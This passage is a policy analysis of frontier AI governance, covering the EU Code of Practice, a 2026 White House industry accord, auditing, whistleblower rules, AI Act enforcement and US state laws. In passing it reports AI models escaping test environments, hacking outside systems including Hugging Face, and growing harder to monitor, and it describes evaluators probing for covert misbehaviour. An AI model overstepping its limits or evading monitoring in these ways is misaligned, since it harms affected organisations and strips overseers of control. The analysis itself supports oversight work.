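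Arnold and Llerena's proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having to decide whether the models had been deceptive. It would probably also have covered the German wiki, where the agents' coordination mattered more than any damage to the site. The main difficulty is defining "unexpected", because models in training behave unexpectedly every day. Regulators would need to define the term and revise the definition as they learned more. Arnold and Llerena accept this and want agencies to have that power.

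OpenAI has moved towards this position. PYMNTS reports that in September the company said the industry had no established standard for disclosing unintended model behaviour during training, testing or use, and promised its own disclosure framework. OpenAI had already asked California to strengthen SB 53. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agent traces, which record what engineers asked for and what the agents did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Traces would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident, but they might also reveal security flaws that other organisations had not yet fixed. Companies could avoid most of that danger by giving the traces to a regulator first and publishing them after the flaws were fixed.

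## Responsibility inside the company and outside audit

Thresholds, tests and incident reports work only if people in the company act on bad news, even when doing so delays their own projects. On the day six companies signed the 2026 accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The EU Code tries to prevent this by dividing responsibility for risk among people with different interests. The accord relies more on an outside auditor and a board committee.

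### Who answers for risk under the EU Code

Commitment 8 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. Measure 8.1 names four responsibilities. A signatory can allocate them to suit its own structure, but the measure also describes an arrangement that counts as compliance if it is appropriate to the risks:

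| Responsibility | Task | Who has it in the Code's arrangement | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | One board member can take the main responsibility |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product | No special rule |
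| Support and monitoring | Help with and check this work, including by conducting risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product | At least one executive, with no explicit ban on running research or product |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help "as appropriate" | The board periodically assesses the processes itself |

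The Code refers to a "management body" with a supervisory and an executive function. In an American company, these are roughly the board of directors and the senior executives. The other levels are the operational teams and any internal or external auditors.

Banks have long used a similar division, on the principle that whoever creates a risk should also have to manage it. If only the chief risk officer were responsible, a head of research could treat safety as another department's problem. But a head of research also has reasons to play down a danger, so a separate executive monitors the work and an auditor reports on it to the board.

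Suppose testers find that a model's filters miss many Welsh-language requests for help with cyberattacks. The head of product has to get the filters fixed. The chief risk officer assesses how much risk remains in the meantime. The head of internal audit investigates why nobody had tested other languages and reports to the board committee, which can question the executives.

The Code bars the risk executive from running research or product, but it doesn't give that executive the power to stop a release. It also doesn't specify who the risk executive reports to, so a company could put that person under its head of research.

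The European Commission report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (DG CNECT, 2026) discusses how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which most needs clarification, and interprets it by its wording, context and purpose. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (preferring the reading that gives a rule practical effect). The report compares the measures with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

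This method helps with the case of a chief risk officer who reports to the head of research. The wording of Measure 8.1 seems to allow this arrangement, since the officer does not run research, but the measure's purpose counts against it, because the officer would be monitoring a person who sets their pay and can dismiss them. A company that wants to rely on the presumption would be safer giving the officer a direct line to the chief executive or the board. The report doesn't change the Code, but a signatory that departs from the checklist should expect questions from the AI Office, because the company's safety framework, which the Office receives, describes how responsibilities are allocated.

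Under Measure 8.2, the board and senior management must oversee whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because safety tests often compete with training for the same chips. The measure does not set a minimum share.

### Staff who raise concerns

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of signs of one. They include incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use. The last is that the company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person reasonably believes the information is true. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations.

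The Code's third draft made non-retaliation a separate commitment. Merging the draft's commitments weakened this wording, because the final text treats non-retaliation as only one possible sign of a healthy culture. A signatory that dismissed a whistleblower would therefore not automatically breach the measure.

Statutes give staff firmer protection. The EU's whistleblower directive covers reports of breaches of the AI Act, and Measure 8.3 leaves it intact. If a worker is treated badly after making a protected report, the employer has to prove it acted for another reason. However, the directive protects reports about breaches of law, so it may not cover a researcher who is worried about a danger that no rule forbids.

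California's SB 53 covers some of those cases. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the law. The employee can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

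SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of legal violations.

Neither Measure 8.3 nor SB 53 clearly protects staff who talk to outside evaluators, because a private evaluator is not an authority. Two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October say they were in this situation, although OpenAI disputes their account. The gap becomes more serious as companies bring more evaluators into their offices.

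California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### How the 2026 accord came about

President Trump's order of June 2026 set up voluntary government reviews of frontier models. On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). By then, several developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and more disclosures followed. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators.

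The accord of 29 September took a different approach from the June order. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as an apparent turn from government scrutiny towards what Trump called "self-policing". The signatories would check themselves and also hire outsiders to check them.

People at the meeting disagreed about how much it had settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants frontier development to slow down, called the accord only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). According to Basu, Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it more as an accomplishment.

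### What the accord promises

Trump posted the text on Truth Social with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes nearly all of it. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it does not hack or access systems in unintended ways
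- an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems get fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure problems get fixed

The companies also promise to meet to set standards and best practices. The text says that as the technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws ..." *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already proposed in June that a federal framework codify recent and pending state laws.

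The accord sets no risk thresholds or deadlines, and Business Standard notes that it also doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method. The board committee has to make sure that problems get fixed, but the company doesn't have to fix them before releasing the model. Companies don't have to publish anything either, so if an auditor found that a company's monitoring barely works, people outside the company might not hear about it.

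### What the signatories have done since September

The accord got its first dates on 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA gives the timetable from the White House statement:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
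| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

Oddly, each company has to hire an auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to check. This could be useful if the auditor points out weak standards before they become final, but an auditor who helps write the standards is less independent when judging the results. It is also unclear whether all six companies will share the same minimum standards or each will write its own.

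The task force, which Trump announced on 4 October as the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around 1 February 2027.

OpenAI has explicitly linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord. ITPro describes their tasks:

- Apollo Research will look for covert misbehaviour by models and check whether OpenAI would detect it.
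- METR will carry out separate assessments of alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish its findings.

Apollo's and METR's work on monitoring fits the accord's description of an external assessment well. Goodfire's work is closer to joint research. If Goodfire's advice shapes how OpenAI trains a model, someone else should judge whether the training worked. None of the four tasks is about safeguards against biological or chemical weapons, although the accord names both dangers. OpenAI could still add such work in later agreements.

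Anthropic engaged METR and the consultancy Accenture in October. The clearest public commitment that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made so far is to the dates agreed in December.

### The accord, the Code and the laws compared

| Matter | 2026 accord | EU Code | Binding law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and deployment | Full process of risk assessment, safeguards and security | AI Act: assess and mitigate systemic risks; SB 53: follow the published framework |
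| Checks inside the company | A team that checks the controls and gets problems fixed | An executive who does not run research or product, plus internal audit | SB 53: describe internal governance practices |
| Outside audit of controls | Every signatory | "As appropriate" | Illinois SB 315: every year from 2028 |
| Board | Independent committee of directors | A board committee or another independent body, unless the company justifies a different arrangement | No committee required by the AI Act or SB 53 |
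| Staff who raise concerns | Not mentioned | Non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture | EU whistleblower directive; SB 53 |

The accord is stricter than the Code on outside audits of a company's controls. The Code requires independent outside evaluators to test most models, but under Commitment 8 a company uses external auditors only "if available" and where appropriate. Those auditors don't have to meet the Code's definition of independence, which applies to evaluators.

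The Code separates roles more strictly than the accord. The accord doesn't prevent a head of research from supervising the team that checks the controls. It also makes that team responsible for both finding problems and getting them fixed, which gives the team a reason not to report that a problem has come back. Under the Code, research and product executives are accountable for fixing problems, while internal audit reports separately to the board.

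The accord does not define an "independent" committee either. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him, however independent they are on paper. An independent committee also needs accurate information. OpenAI's board set up a safety committee in 2024 with authority to delay releases, but directors can't act on warnings that executives dismiss before the board hears them. The accord helps by having the checking team and the auditors report to the committee.

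Article 55 of the AI Act does not prescribe how a company divides responsibilities internally, so Meta, which has not signed the Code, can organise its risk management differently. Meta has promised an external auditor and a board committee only in the accord, which has no legal force.

### Auditing controls and testing models

The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two professions that can reach different conclusions about the same company. Auditors of controls check whether the company does what it has decided to do, while evaluators test what its model can do or tends to do.

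If a company's rules require staff to look at every serious alert about a model within 30 minutes, an auditor would sample past alerts, check the times in the records, ask who can switch the monitoring off, and interview the night staff. A model tester would try to get the model to do something forbidden without setting off an alert.

The audit checks whether staff respond to the monitor's alerts, and the test checks whether the monitor detects attacks, so neither can replace the other. A company whose staff respond promptly could pass the audit even if its monitor misses most attacks. It could also fail the audit because nobody reads the alerts at weekends, even if the monitor works well enough to pass the test. The public would be at risk in both cases.

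The attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's models could escape from their test environment, which a model test might have revealed. The company had also missed or failed to act on warning signs for weeks, and an audit of how it handled alerts would have been a better way to discover that than a model test.

The White House statement of December refers to an external auditor who will "monitor model safety", but the accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls. A company that hired an accounting firm to inspect its procedures would satisfy the accord's text but learn little about what its model can do.

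Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to assess governance, controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified for the whole job. She points to a new product that combines SOC 2, an established type of audit report on a company's controls, with technical tests of AI agents that assessors repeat every quarter. Auditors of frontier models would also need to follow training and internal use, which an examination of finished agents may not cover.

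### When the audited company pays

Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her company, Schellman, sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the omissions are clear from the accord's text.

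Desai gives the example of a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls within a narrow scope. The firm writes a favourable report, and customers mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. If the firm also helped design the controls, it is judging its own work. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review.

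Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act bars audit firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. It makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and it created a public board that inspects audit firms.

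The accord has an independent committee but none of these other protections. The committee receives the auditor's reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to choose the auditor or set the fee. If executives do both, they can replace a critical auditor with a more agreeable one the following year. The companies could give these decisions to the committee without a new law, and they could also agree on a ban like the one in Sarbanes-Oxley. Such a ban might rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor because of their joint business group.

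The Code defines an independent external evaluator more strictly. Besides ruling out dependence on the company, its definition calls for contractual safeguards and conflict of interest policies. A contract could, for example, guarantee the evaluator's fee whatever the result.

### Audit laws and the shortage of auditors

Unlike the laws of California and New York, Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A company that hires an auditor under the accord by the end of 2026 therefore has about a year to practise before the requirement begins. How much the audits reveal will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

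Two California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal more with the auditors themselves. The 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. This would address part of Desai's criticism, although being on a register doesn't prove that an auditor is competent.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, the state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have a defence against some lawsuits. Certification would be voluntary, but the defence would give companies a strong reason to seek it. Companies would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, so how well the system worked would depend on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers. In these versions, neither bill required a frontier developer to commission an audit.

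All of these schemes need qualified people, but few organisations have experience with frontier models. The accord's six signatories have to hire auditors by the same date, and METR already works with two of them. An evaluator with inside access to several companies can compare their practices, but it may also overlook the same problem at all of them.

Large audit firms have more staff, but most of them have never tried to break a model's safeguards. Joint teams are the most practical option for now. Auditors would examine records and procedures, while technical evaluators would test the model and its monitoring. These teams would be expensive, and Desai warns that costly audits could shut out smaller developers. This is less of a problem under the Illinois law, whose revenue test exempts them.

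## Legal force and enforcement

Companies describe both the 2026 accord and the EU Code as voluntary. Ignoring the accord breaks a promise but no law, whereas a company that ignores the Code may be breaking the AI Act, because the duties behind the Code apply whether or not the company has signed it.

A voluntary promise can gain legal force in several ways. A statute can let companies meet its requirements by following a code, as the AI Act does. A statute can also require a company to follow a policy it wrote itself, as California's does. And consumer-protection law can penalise a company that misleads people about what it does.

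### Why signing the EU Code is optional but the duties are not

Article 55(1) of the AI Act sets out the duties on testing, risk reduction, incidents and security. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage codes of practice that explain how to meet these duties. Under Article 55(2), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request.

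A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the regulator must assume that the provider meets the duties the standard covers unless it can show otherwise. Signatories of the Code get weaker protection. They can use the Code to demonstrate compliance because the Commission and the AI Board have found it adequate, but according to the Code's own list of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company could in principle follow every measure and still fail to mitigate a risk as the Act requires. The Commission would find it hard to fine that company, though, because it would have to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently when it did what the Commission had called adequate.

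In its questions and answers on signing the Code, the European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it, and says that signatories will benefit from increased trust. Article 101 of the Act adds a financial incentive, because the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter.

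### What Meta has to show instead

Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He argued that it created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the Act, and warned that it would hold back the development and use of frontier models in Europe.

Kaplan's objection to the scope of the measures has some merit, because the Code includes outside evaluators, a risk executive and a four-week reporting cycle, none of which Article 55 mentions. But any code that explains how to meet a few general duties will be more detailed than the duties themselves, and the Act lets Meta propose other methods. His argument about uncertainty is weaker, because a company that refuses the Code has only the article's general wording to go by.

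The Commission replied that companies that don't sign must show that they comply by other means and may face closer scrutiny. According to its questions and answers, they must report their measures to the AI Office and explain how these fulfil their duties, for instance with a gap analysis that compares the measures with the Code. They should also expect more requests for information and for access to their models throughout the models' lifecycle, because the Office knows less about how these companies work.

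If Meta had tested a model for cyber offence only with its own staff, its gap analysis would have to identify the missing outside test and explain why the internal one was good enough. Meta might argue that its testers report to a separate department and that their methods are published. Meta would then be judged against a Code it had rejected, although its explanation could still be accepted.

The Commission may not be open to that argument. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese reporters that the Act requires developers to have outside experts test very capable models. Her statement describes the Code fairly but goes further than the wording of Article 55. If the Commission fined Meta on this reading, Meta could ask the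 Court of Justice of the EU to decide whether the Act requires outside tests.

### When a signatory breaks or leaves the Code

Breaking the Code does not in itself carry a fine. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, lets the Commission fine a provider that infringes the Act, answers a request for information badly or not at all, fails to take measures the Commission has requested, or refuses access to a model. A breach of the Code still affects a signatory that relies on it to demonstrate compliance, because the signatory then has to prove compliance another way.

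In 2025, the Commission acknowledged that signatories might need time to implement everything in the Code, particularly the cybersecurity measures, and said the AI Office would not necessarily treat delays as broken commitments. Its reason was that the Code had only just been published, which is a much weaker justification in December 2026.

A signatory can withdraw at any time. It then has the same burden as Meta, and its duties under Article 55 don't change. A signature doesn't automatically cover later versions of the Code. The AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any update. A company that kept to the old version would presumably have to justify the differences between the two versions.

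### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, changed neither date (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
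|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must state its purpose and legal basis |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts | Information from the provider is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
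| 101 | Impose fines | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office's first choice remains informal "technical compliance dialogues", but it may use its formal powers where the dialogues are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the detailed rules. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on, and this access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. These powers go far beyond what outside evaluators normally get by agreement, and they make it harder for a company to learn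 the test questions or notice which weakness interests the regulator.

The Commission may struggle to find people to use this access. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research works with OpenAI, so the work that gives them relevant experience also counts against their independence. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, and the Commission can also appoint members of its Scientific Panel directly. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the panel's 60 experts, who include Apollo's co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn. Panel members serve in a personal capacity and must declare their interests.

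The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks convincing at first sight. This power partly makes up for the fact that the AI Office may not receive a Model Report until the day of release.

Fines take longer because the Commission first opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The provider can see the evidence against it, though outside lawyers and experts may have to read the confidential parts on its behalf. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step, even a request for information, restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

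The attack on Hugging Face took place three weeks before these powers began. OpenAI's duties already applied, but the company could argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that predates the power to fine. That defence would not cover failures that continued after 2 August, such as not reporting a known incident.

### From the first requests to the questions of November

The AI Office probably sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The other reported date is 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received one.

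The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, considers misleading. According to Mondaq, such requests are legally binding, and a model provider can be fined for ignoring one or giving a misleading answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic soon got more attention than the rest. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that both had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that help improve AI.

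On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. It wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected Europe, which models were involved and how the companies changed their practices afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. It has also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

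Virkkunen said that all the companies had answered the August requests and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, she said, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, better reporting rules will not be enough. The AI Office would have to check whether each company's monitoring works, and one way would be a model evaluation under Article 92.

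Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step, which investigations could follow. Several news outlets have already called these requests an investigation, which is true in the ordinary sense of the word. By late November the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three non-profits that work on AI policy, urged EU leaders that month to back every further step, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify the computing power and test results that companies declare.

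The limits of the Act may matter more than the Commission's willingness to use it. Some lawyers think the exemption for research and testing puts the summer's incidents outside the Act's scope. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market.

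This reading leaves a gap. If the rules apply only once a model escapes, the Commission could penalise a company for a late report or a slow response, but perhaps not for the mistake that let the model escape, such as a badly sealed sandbox, because that mistake happens during testing. The Commission's best answer is that Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. A court may have to decide how that provision fits with the exemption.

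Staffing is another constraint. Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The chairs who drafted the Code had asked for 100.

### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion:

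0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the €15 million limit applies only to companies with a smaller turnover. The actual fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and could be far below the maximum.

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The version the legislature first passed had limits ten times as high.

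| Law | Maximum | Share of a turnover of 20 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | €600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million each | 0.015% | 79 minutes |

If a company released four models without a test its framework had promised, and each release counted as a separate violation, it would owe at most $4 million in California. In New York it would owe at most $10 million, with up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each of the other three. A large developer could still treat either penalty as a minor cost of releasing its models sooner. Unlike the European limit, the American limits do not rise with a company's revenue.

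A lawsuit by a state attorney general can still hurt a company more than the penalty does. It may force the company to disclose internal messages, and it gives customers and investors reason to ask questions. The state laws therefore depend heavily on the effect of bad publicity.

### When a state law makes a company keep its own promises

A large developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its published framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so customers and rivals who notice a breach can complain but cannot enforce the framework themselves.

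One objection to legally enforcing developers' own frameworks is that it rewards vague promises. A developer breaks the law if it skips the 20 working days of outside cyber tests that its framework guarantees for every new frontier model, but a developer whose framework says only that it "may engage external experts where appropriate" can legally skip such tests.

Some rules limit how vague a framework can be. SB 53 lists subjects that every framework must address, including thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, so a company can't leave out a difficult one. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with a vague framework would therefore risk breaking the law if it claimed rigorous outside testing that it had not commissioned. A company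 that sells in Europe must also give the AI Office more precise commitments, so writing a loose framework for California saves it little work.

None of this forces the public document to be precise, and the larger companies' behavior has been largely consistent with the objection. Anthropic and OpenAI's separate compliance documents cover more dangers than their voluntary policies, which is a gain from regulation. But a company can make its ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

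The rules on revision also leave a gap, because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. It might weaken a test requirement, release a model the next day and publish the change four weeks later. California could argue that the published version still bound the company when it released the model, but the statute is unclear on this point. A rule that changes take effect only on publication would close the gap and add almost no burden.

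The objection about vague wording is strongest for thresholds and promises to stop, where companies have the most to lose from being clear. It is weaker for procedures, since an outsider can check a commitment such as testing models every quarter. Minimum standards for the content of a framework would deal with most of the problem, and the EU Code shows that such standards are possible. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could also help, if auditors have to criticise promises that are too vague to check.

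### Misleading statements about safety

A company's statements can have legal consequences even where no AI law applies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. For decades the agency has enforced this ban against companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no general federal law required those policies.

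The same reasoning could apply to safety claims. "We take safety seriously" is too vague to be false, but "Independent experts test every model before release" is a factual claim, and a company that kept it on its website after the tests had stopped would risk enforcement. Promises about the future are harder to judge. A company that promised to pause has probably deceived people if it never intended to, but probably not if it meant the promise and later changed its mind in public. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier for businesses that choose a supplier partly on its safety record than for people who use a free chatbot.

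On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An inquiry gathers evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation.

If the FTC found a developer's safety claim deceptive, the immediate penalty might be small, because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order that forbids the practice, and it can seek large sums if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. An FTC order about safety claims could therefore give a voluntary promise more force than SB 53 does, but only after the company had broken first the promise and then the order. State attorneys general can bring similar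 cases under their own consumer laws, often with fines for a first violation.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a voluntary code of conduct it has undertaken to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, the company must have told consumers that the code binds it, and the breach must be likely to affect their decisions. Most of the Seoul commitments would not be firm enough. The promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 might have been, but few consumers would have chosen a chatbot because of that promise.

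### Promises that nobody can enforce

Outside these consumer rules, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord have no legal force. Neither is a contract or a statute, and neither gives an authority the power to investigate or penalise a signatory. The British and South Korean governments can ask a Seoul signatory why it has not published a framework, but the company doesn't have to answer. If a signatory of the accord hired no auditor by the December deadline, a court would have no law to apply, but the company would annoy the White House, which has other ways to put pressure on AI companies, such as export controls.

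Such promises can still become enforceable if a company repeats them in a legally binding document. If OpenAI included the accord's commitment to a board committee in its California framework, the state's attorney general could sue if the committee never met. A company that wants to remain free to depart from the accord will leave it out of that framework.

### Federal attempts to override the state laws

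SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose penalties under state law, and since 2025 the White House and some members of Congress have tried to limit state AI laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law (pre-emption), but the president can't override a state law with an executive order alone.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds. On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so give way to them. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such authority. Colorado replaced the AI law at the centre of the dispute before a court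 ruled on it, so the legal theory remains untested.

Political pressure has been more effective. In February the White House wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill with California's compute threshold and similar duties. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state with less money or influence than California may give in without being sued.

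Only Congress could settle the matter, and its plans have changed several times in six months. In June, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the block. Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act of July was narrower, but it would still have blocked new state duties on the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

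Trahan's November rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

A federal floor would be hard to apply. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 72 hours to report any escape from a test environment, while a state gave them 24 hours but required a report only if somebody was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter but its coverage would be narrower, so either law could be considered more protective. Unless Congress said who decides, courts would have to compare the laws provision by provision.

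The technology industry wants one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that differing state definitions create uncertainty and cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point about small businesses has little relevance to frontier laws, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. California, New York and Illinois have also copied each other's definitions closely, so state laws are quite uniform so far. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objected on the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

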